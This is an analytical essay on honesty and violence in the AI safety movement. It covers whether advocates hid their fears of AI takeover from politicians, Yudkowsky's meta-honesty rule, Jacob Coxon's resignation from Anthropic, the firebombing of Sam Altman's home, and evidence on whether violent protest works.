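Some of the objections were about appearances, like Hall's warning of damage to other organisations, and a movement that cares only about appearances would learn to hide its mistakes better. Robinson said explicitly that he was disappointed by the decision itself and not just by its effect on CEA's work. He objected that a charity asking people to trust it with money owes them a higher standard.

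But Ellison was easy to criticize. Everyone knew what she had done, a court had convicted her, and Manifund, with two full-time staff, could not punish anyone who complained. Chen estimated that it moved about $10 million a year, compared with at least $1 billion for the whole movement. The person under suspicion in 2018, by contrast, was a likeable insider with no criminal record, and by 2022 he was paying for much of the movement's work. To prepare for another such person, members would need a way to report doubts about a major donor to someone who doesn't depend on that donor's money.

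## Have AI safety advocates bent the truth for the cause?

Some AI safety advocates have kept quiet about how dangerous they think AI is because they expected to get further with politicians that way. There is much less evidence that they tell outright lies. Many people in the movement have to describe a strange-sounding danger to someone who doubts it, while hardly any will ever be in a position to steal billions of dollars. If high stakes tempt people to act wrongly, they should do so most often in these conversations, especially as Greaves and MacAskill accept that minor moral constraints give way when enough is at stake.

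### Four ways to mislead

An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports a definition of dishonesty by two researchers, Huppert and Levine: "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". That covers dodging a question as well as lying. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will seize control from humanity and a 2% chance that terrorists will use it to make a deadly virus. When a senator asks about the dangers of AI, the adviser could mislead in four ways:

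1. lying, by saying that a takeover is very unlikely
2. withholding a belief, by never mentioning takeover
3. choosing a message for its effect, by dwelling on the virus because it is easier to believe
4. hiding funding or ties, by not saying that a foundation worried about takeover pays the adviser's salary

Of lying, withholding beliefs and selecting arguments, only lying requires a false statement. Withholding and selecting are often innocent, because nobody can say everything they believe and every speaker chooses arguments to suit the audience. They become dishonest when the speaker can see that the listener is being misled about something important.

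Hiding ties can be dishonest even if all the advice is true. One possible explanation is that acting honestly means following the rules that others have entrusted you to follow, as the philosophers Nick Laskowski and Nathan Robert Howard argue in a paper described in the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026). Those rules often include declaring an interest.

### "EA Has a Lying Problem"

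In 2016 some effective altruists exposed Intentional Insights, a small non-profit run by Gleb Tsipursky. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* reports that the group claimed "active collaborations" with EA organisations after contact as slight as having its questions about web traffic answered. In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin argued in "EA Has A Lying Problem" that more respected people in the movement had similar habits.

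In *Between honesty and perjury*, her friend Hoffman reviews her main examples. Ben Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, had suggested that critics show their posts to an organisation before publishing them. He had also said that answering criticism might bring little benefit, since it doesn't directly help growth or fundraising. Robert Wiblin had pledged to give away 10% of his income for life, but said he would drop the pledge if he stopped thinking it was for the best. Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had called the evidence for handing out leaflets "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods", while admitting elsewhere that it was extremely weak.

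Constantin retracted her headline five days later. In *Response to criticism*, Constantin (2017) wrote, "None of the things I quoted were lies," and apologised for exaggerating. She had told critics that she exaggerated on purpose, but now attributed that to an emotional outburst.

Her underlying complaint is more defensible than her headline. ACE's sentence about leaflets may have been literally true, because the evidence for other methods was weak too, but a donor would probably have taken it as a recommendation. People had been objecting to the page since 2015. ACE replied in the comments on *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (2017), a response to Constantin by forum member Raemon. ACE denied intending to deceive, added a disclaimer and took down a calculator that estimated how many animals a donation would spare. One of its staff blamed the communications team, himself included, for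 not passing on the researchers' doubts. That explanation is believable, but ACE changed the page only after a public row.

Todd said he wanted critics to check their facts, not ask permission, because false but memorable accusations have destroyed organisations. Hoffman thought this was good practice for anyone but objected to asking it only of critics. Readers who see vetted criticism and unvetted praise will think too highly of the organisation.

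None of these examples involved an appeal to the fate of humanity. The closest came in the replies to Constantin, where Holly Elmore, who later led the campaign group PauseAI US, asked how many lives it was worth sacrificing to treat the public with extra respect. *EA has a lying problem* (Young, 2022) reproduces her comment that keeping the movement alive "might be worth some compromises". Tsipursky told people who refused to lie that they shouldn't pretend to care about doing the most good, but the movement had already thrown him out. Elmore was talking about donations that save lives today, so people can reason this way without being longtermists.

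Ordinary charities also emphasize their most favorable evidence, but few keep a public list of their mistakes, as GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and ACE did. GiveWell's list included the clearest case of undisclosed ties in the movement's history. In 2007 its co-founder Karnofsky recommended GiveWell on websites without saying he ran it, and its board demoted and fined him.

### Yudkowsky's rule for lying

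Yudkowsky had long tried never to say anything literally false. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he explained why he didn't recommend this to everyone. Answering "How are you?" truthfully on a bad day takes quick wits, and nobody should tell the truth to Nazis looking for Jews in the attic. Refusing to comment doesn't solve the problem, because people who refuse only when they have something to hide give the secret away.

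He proposed that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and that they should be completely honest when asked about the circumstances in which they would lie. The questioner, in turn, should ask about hypothetical cases and not use them to fish for secrets.

Suppose Yudkowsky tells a friend that he stayed at home last night. If he has said that he would lie to protect a fugitive but not to conceal a date, the friend can conclude that he wasn't on a date, but not that he wasn't protecting a fugitive. He warned in capital letters that the rule doesn't permit people to lie just because they are honest about when they would. Under the rule, people should make only exceptions they would defend in public.

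Yudkowsky asked himself what he would do if he robbed a bank during a mental breakdown and nobody found out. He thought he might hide it "rather than letting my work be trashed for no reason". He would still tell people who needed to know whether they could rely on him, give up some positions of trust, and stop lying once people were openly asking. He was appealing to the importance of his work, though with heavy qualifications. Someone else who thought their work vital might copy the exception and forget the qualifications. But very few campaigners of any kind have told the public in advance when they might deceive it.

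The rule mainly covers false statements, but people can mislead without making any. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* makes this objection, noting that ordinary language is ambiguous. Yudkowsky himself cited a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 people on lies meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. An advocate who says nothing false may therefore feel honest while the listener feels deceived.

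### Did advocates hide how worried they were?

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, accused much of the field of deceiving the public in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed a pause in AI development with researchers, investors and politicians, and too many told them that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, would be great but wouldn't happen. These people thought asking for it would make them look extreme, so they asked for less and kept quiet about the rest, while avoiding outright lies.

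Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die unless AGI progress stopped.

Some replies disputed the facts. One reader called the post "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial", and said many of the people it criticised thought regulation short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. Another said they would happily press a magic button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but didn't think a general pause would be good government policy. Both replies weaken the charge, because people aren't hiding anything when they campaign for the policy they think would work best.

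A third reader, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, gave the most useful account. Many of these people argued for regulation by warning that AI could help someone make biological weapons. They did fear this, but the reader guessed that most feared an AI takeover more and thought officials would find it harder to believe. The reader didn't consider this approach lying unless someone had asked them directly about takeover, but found it worrying. Officials who could act were getting advice from people who thought superintelligence might transform the world by 2028 and weren't telling them so.

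The same reader described pressure on newcomers to stick to the message. If amateurs present a policy badly, congressional staff may laugh at it and at anyone who proposes it later. The reader had also heard second-hand of an effective altruist in Washington who lost standing after speaking openly about takeover. This looks like the self-censorship Janis described, but it seems to come from fear of ridicule by outsiders and to have little to do with faith in the group's goodness.

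Another commenter gave an example from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, said that he didn't know and that it was a very difficult question, then recommended testing, audits and controls on computing power. The commenter thought Matheny's real views were more definite. Someone else replied that calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch, and added that the heads of the leading AI companies had by then signed a public warning about extinction. An expert can sincerely be that uncertain, so without evidence of what Matheny privately believed, his answer is a weak example of dishonesty.

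People closer to government tended to be more forgiving. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but grew more sympathetic to policy staff after moving to Washington. They thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, but agreed that people who hide their beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else.

Alfour defended his wording in *On lies and liars*, where he defined lying as passing on information that predictably makes people more wrong. This definition includes accidents, so calling someone a liar in this sense doesn't imply that they meant to deceive. He also cited the stakes as a reason for more honesty, writing that the standards should be extremely high when the subject is human extinction.

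His best point was about how honest people come to repeat falsehoods. A newcomer to a group raises a reasonable concern and gets an answer that longtime members have refined on earlier newcomers. The answer sounds convincing, so the newcomer sincerely passes it on. This is closer to what Janis described than a secret plan to mislead would be, and it is probably more common.

In February, Alfour (2026) renewed the complaint in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He argued that most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, while policy organisations worry too much about looking respectable. He had devised a rival campaign that tells politicians about the risk directly, so he has a stake in the argument.

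All advocacy groups choose their arguments. Environmentalists often promote wind farms to conservative voters as a source of jobs, and few people mind, because the wind farms cut emissions whatever the voters' reasons for supporting them. AI is different if the worry advocates don't mention calls for a different policy. An official who has heard only about biological weapons might tighten checks on laboratories that make DNA and think the problem solved, but those checks would do little about an AI system that escapes human control. Advocates who believe AI takeover is the greater danger therefore have a practical reason to mention it, as well as a moral one.

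Some campaigners think the movement is too scrupulous. According to *Effective altruists and rationalists views*, the podcaster John Sherman, who set out to warn the public about extinction from AI, criticised effective altruists and rationalists for being reluctant to use even ordinary marketing. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that they will say anything for the cause.

### Who pays for the advice?

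In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and other foundations and scientific societies also pay for fellows in Congress, so the arrangement was neither secret nor unusual. But a senator's constituents wouldn't know to look in a foundation's grants database, and the advisers were working on laws their funder cared about.

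Even insiders find these ties confusing. In *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, Gooen asked in March 2025 for a public explanation of how Open Philanthropy and effective altruism (EA) were related. He had the impression that Open Philanthropy paid for most EA activity while trying to avoid responsibility for the movement. If members don't know how closely the two are connected, a journalist who quotes three apparently independent groups can easily miss that they share a funder.

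### Was Jacob Coxon's resignation staged?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were developing the technology irresponsibly. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He also warned about underestimating what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), a story from the Associated Press. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

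In "Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook", Ben Goertzel accused effective altruists of organising the publicity. Goertzel runs the AI company SingularityNET and helped popularise the term AGI. He was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, so he knows the movement, but he has argued against its fears since at least 2010.

Coxon's best answer is that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares could rise if he damaged a rival, or fall if he frightened governments into restricting the whole industry.

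This is a good reply to anyone who thinks he was advertising Anthropic. It doesn't settle whether he had help, because people can organise a campaign without hoping to profit from it. Mills doesn't mention any organiser, but she was interviewing him about his reasons for leaving, not investigating who had promoted his post.

Coxon's comments in the interview make him look sincere. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but was worried about what competition would lead it to do later. Someone trying to cause as much alarm as possible would probably have left out the first point. The headline called him a whistleblower, although he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing.

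Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe was selective, because they don't all agree. But Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply is direct evidence that someone building AI takes the danger seriously. Hubinger, who had urged effective altruists to condemn fraud when FTX was collapsing, belongs to the same community, so his agreement isn't independent evidence that the danger is real.

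Coxon cited the highest possible stakes as a reason to quit and speak out, not as an excuse for saying anything untrue. If friends did help him plan the announcement, that would be normal. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, had help from a non-profit legal group and a public relations firm, and the documents were still genuine. An undisclosed campaign would be a reason to trust Coxon's helpers less, but it would have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

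### Why nobody knows how common it is

Known cases can't show how common deception is, because successful deception leaves no public record. Three known cases would imply about six in total if half of all deceptions come to light, but about 300 if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI safety, or for the political parties and companies that people compare it with. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, nearly half of respondents said that few or none of their elected officials were honest, but this measures suspicion rather than how often politicians lie.

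People who notice a slanted message often don't mention it. *Deep honesty* points out that they have little reason to, since the speaker may slant the next one more carefully. Insiders have more to lose by speaking up. In the comments on *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, one member said they kept several criticisms of EA private because of the social consequences, and another replied that the same was true of at least a dozen people. The most honest members may also see the least deception, because anyone planning to mislead the public would avoid discussing it in front of them.

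An anonymous survey could help measure how many policy workers have ever given an official a lower estimate of the danger than they believed. Each person would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and otherwise answer truthfully. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission or came from the coin. If 600 out of 1,000 people said yes, about 500 of those answers would be due to the coin. The other 100 would come from the 500 people who had to answer truthfully, which suggests a rate of about 20%. The survey would still miss people who had talked themselves into the more convenient belief.

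Organisations could also publish their staff's anonymous estimates of each danger next to the briefings they give politicians, along with the names of their main funders. A large gap between the estimates and the briefings would show that a group was withholding its main worry. For a public resignation like Coxon's, it would help to know who saw the statement beforehand, who contacted journalists and whether anyone was paid to promote it. Manifund's donors learned that "Carol" was Caroline Ellison only because Chen told them. When nobody chooses to reveal a deception, it will usually come out only through a leak or a lawsuit.

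## Does believing that AI may kill everyone commit a person to violence?

Believing that AI may kill everyone doesn't commit a person to violence. To support an attack, they would also have to believe that it would make extinction less likely and that this would justify it. Nearly every prominent person in AI safety denies at least one of these claims. The question became urgent in April 2026, when a man who had written about human extinction allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI. Some critics said the movement's warnings had encouraged him, while others said that people who condemned the attack couldn't really believe those warnings.

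### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. State prosecutors accuse him of trying to murder both Altman and a security guard, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he faces eight state charges and two federal ones.

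Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that argued against AI, discussed the danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", and called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)). He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to commit crimes, he must "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere".

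Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May (Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis. The district attorney said in April there was no evidence of mental illness, but by July a court had heard of a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers weren't seeking that for the time being, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police were also trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him (Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

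His known connection to organised campaigning is slight. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, said he had no role in the group. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and other advocacy groups condemned the attack.

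### The critics' argument

Some opponents of the movement thought these condemnations couldn't be honest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples from X. One person wrote that anyone who expected Altman to cause human extinction must think assassination "clearly justified". Another told the movement to have "the courage of your convictions" or shut up. Spelled out, their argument goes like this:

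1. The people developing AI will probably kill everyone unless someone stops them.
2. Attacking them would make this less likely.
3. An attack that makes human extinction less likely is justified.
4. Attacking them is therefore justified.
5. So anyone who believes in the danger but condemns the attack is either insincere or inconsistent.

The claim Yudkowsky rejects is that attacking developers would help. The posts rarely mention this claim, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state.

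### Would an attack make extinction less likely?

Yudkowsky accepts the argument's premise about the danger. He thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. But in an essay written soon after the attack, he argued that violence against AI developers would do nothing to prevent this.

Yudkowsky pointed out that AI development doesn't depend on any one person, company or city. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up, its researchers would move to other companies, and if a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly. In his view, only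 a worldwide ban would help, and violence makes governments and the public less willing to listen to the people asking for one.

Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, said that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, that a global treaty would cut this to 10%, and that the treaty has a 10% chance of coming into force. The overall risk is 46%. If an attack does nothing to slow AI but lowers the treaty's chances to 9%, the risk rises to 46.4%. Someone who puts the risk without a treaty at 90%, but agrees with the other estimates, would calculate a rise from 82% to 82.8%, which is twice as large, because losing support for a treaty does more harm when AI is more dangerous.

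Yudkowsky also compared the attacker to a parent who kills puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however desperate the parent was. One reader objected that a would-be attacker wouldn't recognise himself in this story, because AI executives, unlike the puppies, are connected to the problem, and the attacker probably thinks that removing an executive would gain time. Another reader pointed out that "violence doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "violence helps less than peaceful methods", and feared that overstating the case would put off the people who most needed to hear it.

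These are fair criticisms. Yudkowsky accepts that there could be a slight delay, so his argument depends on the political damage outweighing the benefit of that delay. That is very plausible for an attack on one executive, but it is a political judgment, not a logical certainty.

### Why he accepts force by governments

Yudkowsky supports the use of force by governments to restrict AI development. He wants a treaty under which countries would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres and run them under international supervision. He wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Opponents often say that he proposed "nuking" data centres, which he calls a fabrication. A reader found an older interview in which he imagined a treaty enforced with nuclear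 weapons, but he had already withdrawn that remark and apologised for it.

One critic argued that someone who accepts force on this scale can object to smaller acts of violence only on the grounds that they don't work. Yudkowsky replied that lawful force is fundamentally different because people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a few sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules anyone can learn. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't come for them, but nobody can learn the rules of every angry stranger. Under his treaty, Altman would have nothing to fear as long as he didn't build a superintelligence.

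Most people accept some version of this distinction, since they want burglars sent to prison but not locked in a neighbour's cellar. A reader on LessWrong objected that lawful governments can use force unpredictably. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I in defence of rules that the king was breaking, and many modern governments use force capriciously. The objection shows that governments aren't always in the right, but it doesn't justify an attack on a private home by someone who follows only his own rules.

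The distinction makes Yudkowsky's position consistent, but it doesn't show that he avoids ends-justify-means reasoning. An airstrike could kill people who merely work at a data centre, and a nuclear war could kill millions who had nothing to do with it. He defends taking these risks because he believes the alternative is everyone's death. Supporters of nuclear deterrence reason similarly, and hardly anyone calls them terrorists. Still, for anyone worried about how far longtermists would go, the treaty deserves more scrutiny than what they say about lone attackers.

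### What research says about violent protest

Yudkowsky wrote that statistics show nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in countries where the police otherwise function. He didn't cite any statistics, and one unconvinced reader asked what they were.

The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who in 2011 compared 323 campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. However, these were mass movements with at least a thousand participants. People may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is already hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

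Another reader had reviewed research on protests, which seemed a closer match for the firebombing than a civil war, and cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Nima Orazani and colleagues. It combined experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some made up, and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about nonviolent protest improved their opinion of the cause a little, by 0.25 standard deviations. Reading about violent protest changed it by −0.04 on average, with a plausible range from −0.19 to 0.12, so it might have slightly lowered their opinion, slightly raised it or had no effect.

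This is good evidence for staying peaceful, but much weaker evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence, because the violent protests in these experiments had little effect on people's views on average.

Someone else replied that such experiments miss one way violence works, which is that a violent group that succeeds can frighten people out of criticising it, or even out of calling it violent. The experiments do leave this out, because a person filling in a questionnaire about distant strangers has nothing to fear from them. The same person suspected that nobody would want to publish a paper showing that violent protest works, but such papers exist. In 2019 Ryan Enos and colleagues reported that voters near the 1992 Los Angeles riot became more supportive of spending on public schools.

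Other studies of real events suggest the opposite. In 2020, the political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote nearby, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Max Abrahms's 2006 study covers violence more like an attack on someone's home. He looked at 28 groups that the American government classed as terrorists and found that they had achieved only about 7% of their 42 policy aims. Groups like these often want things that no method would get them, so violence probably explains less of their failure than the figure suggests.

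The most awkward finding for Yudkowsky is that when one faction of a movement used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate faction, apparently because it looked reasonable by comparison. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported this in 2022. Participants in their experiments judged invented animal rights and climate groups, so it would be rash to extend the result to attempted murder. The effect also requires the public to tell the factions apart, but after the attack on Altman some commentators blamed everyone who had warned about extinction.

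A sceptic of Yudkowsky's claim mentioned the Weather Underground, whose members bombed American government buildings in the 1970s. Some later got good university jobs, which shows that universities were willing to forgive them, but not that the bombings achieved any of the group's aims.

Based on this research, attacking AI developers would probably fail and harm the cause. But nobody has studied a case much like this one, so the research can't rule out exceptions.

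### Is "it wouldn't work" a good enough reason?

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky had explained at length why violence fails but said little about why it is wrong. When people asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it could stop AI, he said no and linked to his 2008 essay on why people shouldn't trust their own noble excuses. Others in AI safety said that trying to murder Altman was evil for all the usual reasons, but that saying so was unlikely to persuade anyone already considering it.

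Mowshowitz was firmer, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective." So he denies that reducing the risk of extinction would be enough to justify an attack, which defeats the critics' argument whatever the research shows. He also thinks violence is ineffective, which gives him a separate reason to reject it.

He defended people who give only the practical reason against violence, saying they focus on it because it is the less obvious of the two. He thought it absurd to treat them as secret supporters of violence for not adding that they would oppose it even if it worked, and compared this to demanding "would you still love me if I was a worm?" He is right that the omission proves nothing. Someone who says that torture produces bad intelligence isn't admitting that they would use it if the intelligence were good.

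But the practical reason is less reliable, because it depends on hope. In the treaty example, an attack is a mistake because it makes a treaty less likely. That argument is weaker for someone who has decided that no treaty is coming, and people may be most dangerous when they despair. A moral objection to killing doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Since some people in AI safety are very pessimistic, the movement has good reason to make both arguments.

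The moral objection also has a problem, because Mowshowitz exempts only force that the state uses to enforce the law. Readers replied that many states began in rebellion and that overthrowing a corrupt one can require violence. Most people also admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. An opponent can fairly ask why someone who expects AI to kill everyone shouldn't see themselves as one of those officers.

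The officers lived under a dictatorship that left them no lawful way to stop a man they knew was already murdering millions. An AI executive is doing legal work that many well-informed people expect to benefit humanity, in a country where opponents can protest, sue and vote. Those opponents also have to guess whether the work will kill anyone.

Another reason not to let people act on their own estimate of the stakes is that their opponents have estimates too. Mowshowitz notes that some enthusiasts call anyone who delays AI a murderer, because AI might cure diseases. If sincere belief in enormous stakes committed people to violence, those enthusiasts and safety campaigners would have to attack each other.

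### Would a sincere believer do more?

Violence is a poor test of sincerity, yet the critics' argument assumes that sincere believers would use it. Millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and almost none of them attack clinics. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to be used eventually if every country got them. They spent years building the agreements that slowed the spread of the weapons, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

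Peaceful sacrifices are a better test of people's convictions than violence. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested, and Guido Reichstadter, of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside the company's offices in 2025. The best of the mocking posts is about people who fear AI companies but pay them $200 a month. Cancelling a subscription hurts nobody, so failing to cancel is better evidence about someone's convictions than refusing to commit murder.

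Mowshowitz sees the demand for consistency as a trap in which people who support violence are dangerous and must be stopped, while people who oppose it can't be serious and may be ignored. Yudkowsky suspects that some of the taunters want an attack because it would help their side, and he urged young people in the movement not to let them provoke one. A few critics may want that, but others seem honestly puzzled that anyone could expect extinction and still rule out force. If prosecutors have quoted Moreno-Gama's document correctly, he made the same mistake as the critics and thought he had to commit a crime to show that he was sincere.

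The Zizians are the clearest case of people from the rationalist community turning to violence. They were a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who combined fears about AI with militant veganism and an unusual theory of decision-making on which people should never give in to threats. Six people died between 2022 and early 2025 in incidents that the authorities connect with the group: a landlord in California, a married couple in Pennsylvania, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's associates. Prosecutors charged several other associates with murder or lesser crimes. The four outsiders had no known connection with AI development, and no public evidence shows that anyone killed them to prevent extinction, so the case is better evidence of how a small, isolated group can radicalise itself than of where fear of AI leads. Rationalists had shut LaSota out of their events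 years earlier, and some had published warnings about the group. In 2019, LaSota and three others were arrested for disrupting a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Anna Salamon, who helped found the organisation, later said that in hindsight it had been creating the conditions for a cult.

### Which words make violence more likely?

Mowshowitz thought most people who warn about extinction had behaved well, but a few needed to change how they talk. He asked them to stop calling people "evil" or "murderers", and especially "mass murderers" or "child murderers". He also told them not to respond to an attack by asking what anyone expected, saying that AI companies had brought it on themselves, or calling violence the inevitable result of a failure to stop those companies. He wanted people to drop these phrases even if they thought they were accurate.

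He defended plain statements about cause and effect. In his view, people who think that building superintelligence will kill everyone should say so and give their estimate of the probability. They may also call an advanced AI system a weapon of mass destruction if they think it is one. He accepted the statement "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but not "anyone who is trying to build it is a mass murderer".

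This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a listener who accepts the first statement may well infer the second. One of his readers thought it odd to separate causing a death from being to blame for it, since drunk drivers go to prison for killing people they never meant to hurt. But most AI developers don't believe that they are going to kill everyone, so calling them "mass murderers" accuses them of an intention they probably don't have. It also shifts attention from a process that only governments could stop to a person whom an individual could attack.

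His advice conflicts somewhat with the candour demanded by people such as Leahy and Alfour, who think advocates already hide too much. A campaigner who thinks an executive is evil would have to keep quiet about it. This loss of candour seems acceptable, because the campaigner can still tell the public everything relevant to the danger and to what governments should do about it.

Moreno-Gama's case doesn't show whether such language matters. His lawyer says he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" to deal with the danger from AI (Associated Press (2026)). Mowshowitz didn't know whether campaigners' rhetoric had influenced Moreno-Gama or whether Moreno-Gama had sought them out because he already agreed. He still thought PauseAI should take the possible effects of its language more seriously. The group's statement had called its movement the peaceful path and said the world needed it to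 avoid extreme situations like this one. Mowshowitz thought this risked inflaming things for little gain.

Some critics wanted more than a change of tone. One commentator wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to violence and had to stop, without discussing whether the idea was true. Mowshowitz accused a White House official of treating talk of extinction as incitement, and someone else called for an end to "non-expert activism". Altman, referring to a critical magazine article about him, wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", though he later said he regretted his choice of words.

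Yudkowsky replied that a belief doesn't become false because someone might use it to argue for violence. He agreed that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and said that they do. But he didn't think a whole society should avoid an important subject because a disturbed person might react badly to it. The same standard would silence people who warn about climate change, abortion or war. Critics can reasonably ask campaigners not to single out individuals for hatred, but critics who demand that campaigners stop mentioning extinction are assuming that the campaigners are wrong about it.

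It might not make AI executives much safer either. The reaction that frightened Mowshowitz most came from Instagram comments, where ordinary people with no apparent interest in AI safety cheered the attack. He expects that over the next several years, most worries about AI-related violence will involve people angry about things like lost jobs and data centres rather than extinction.
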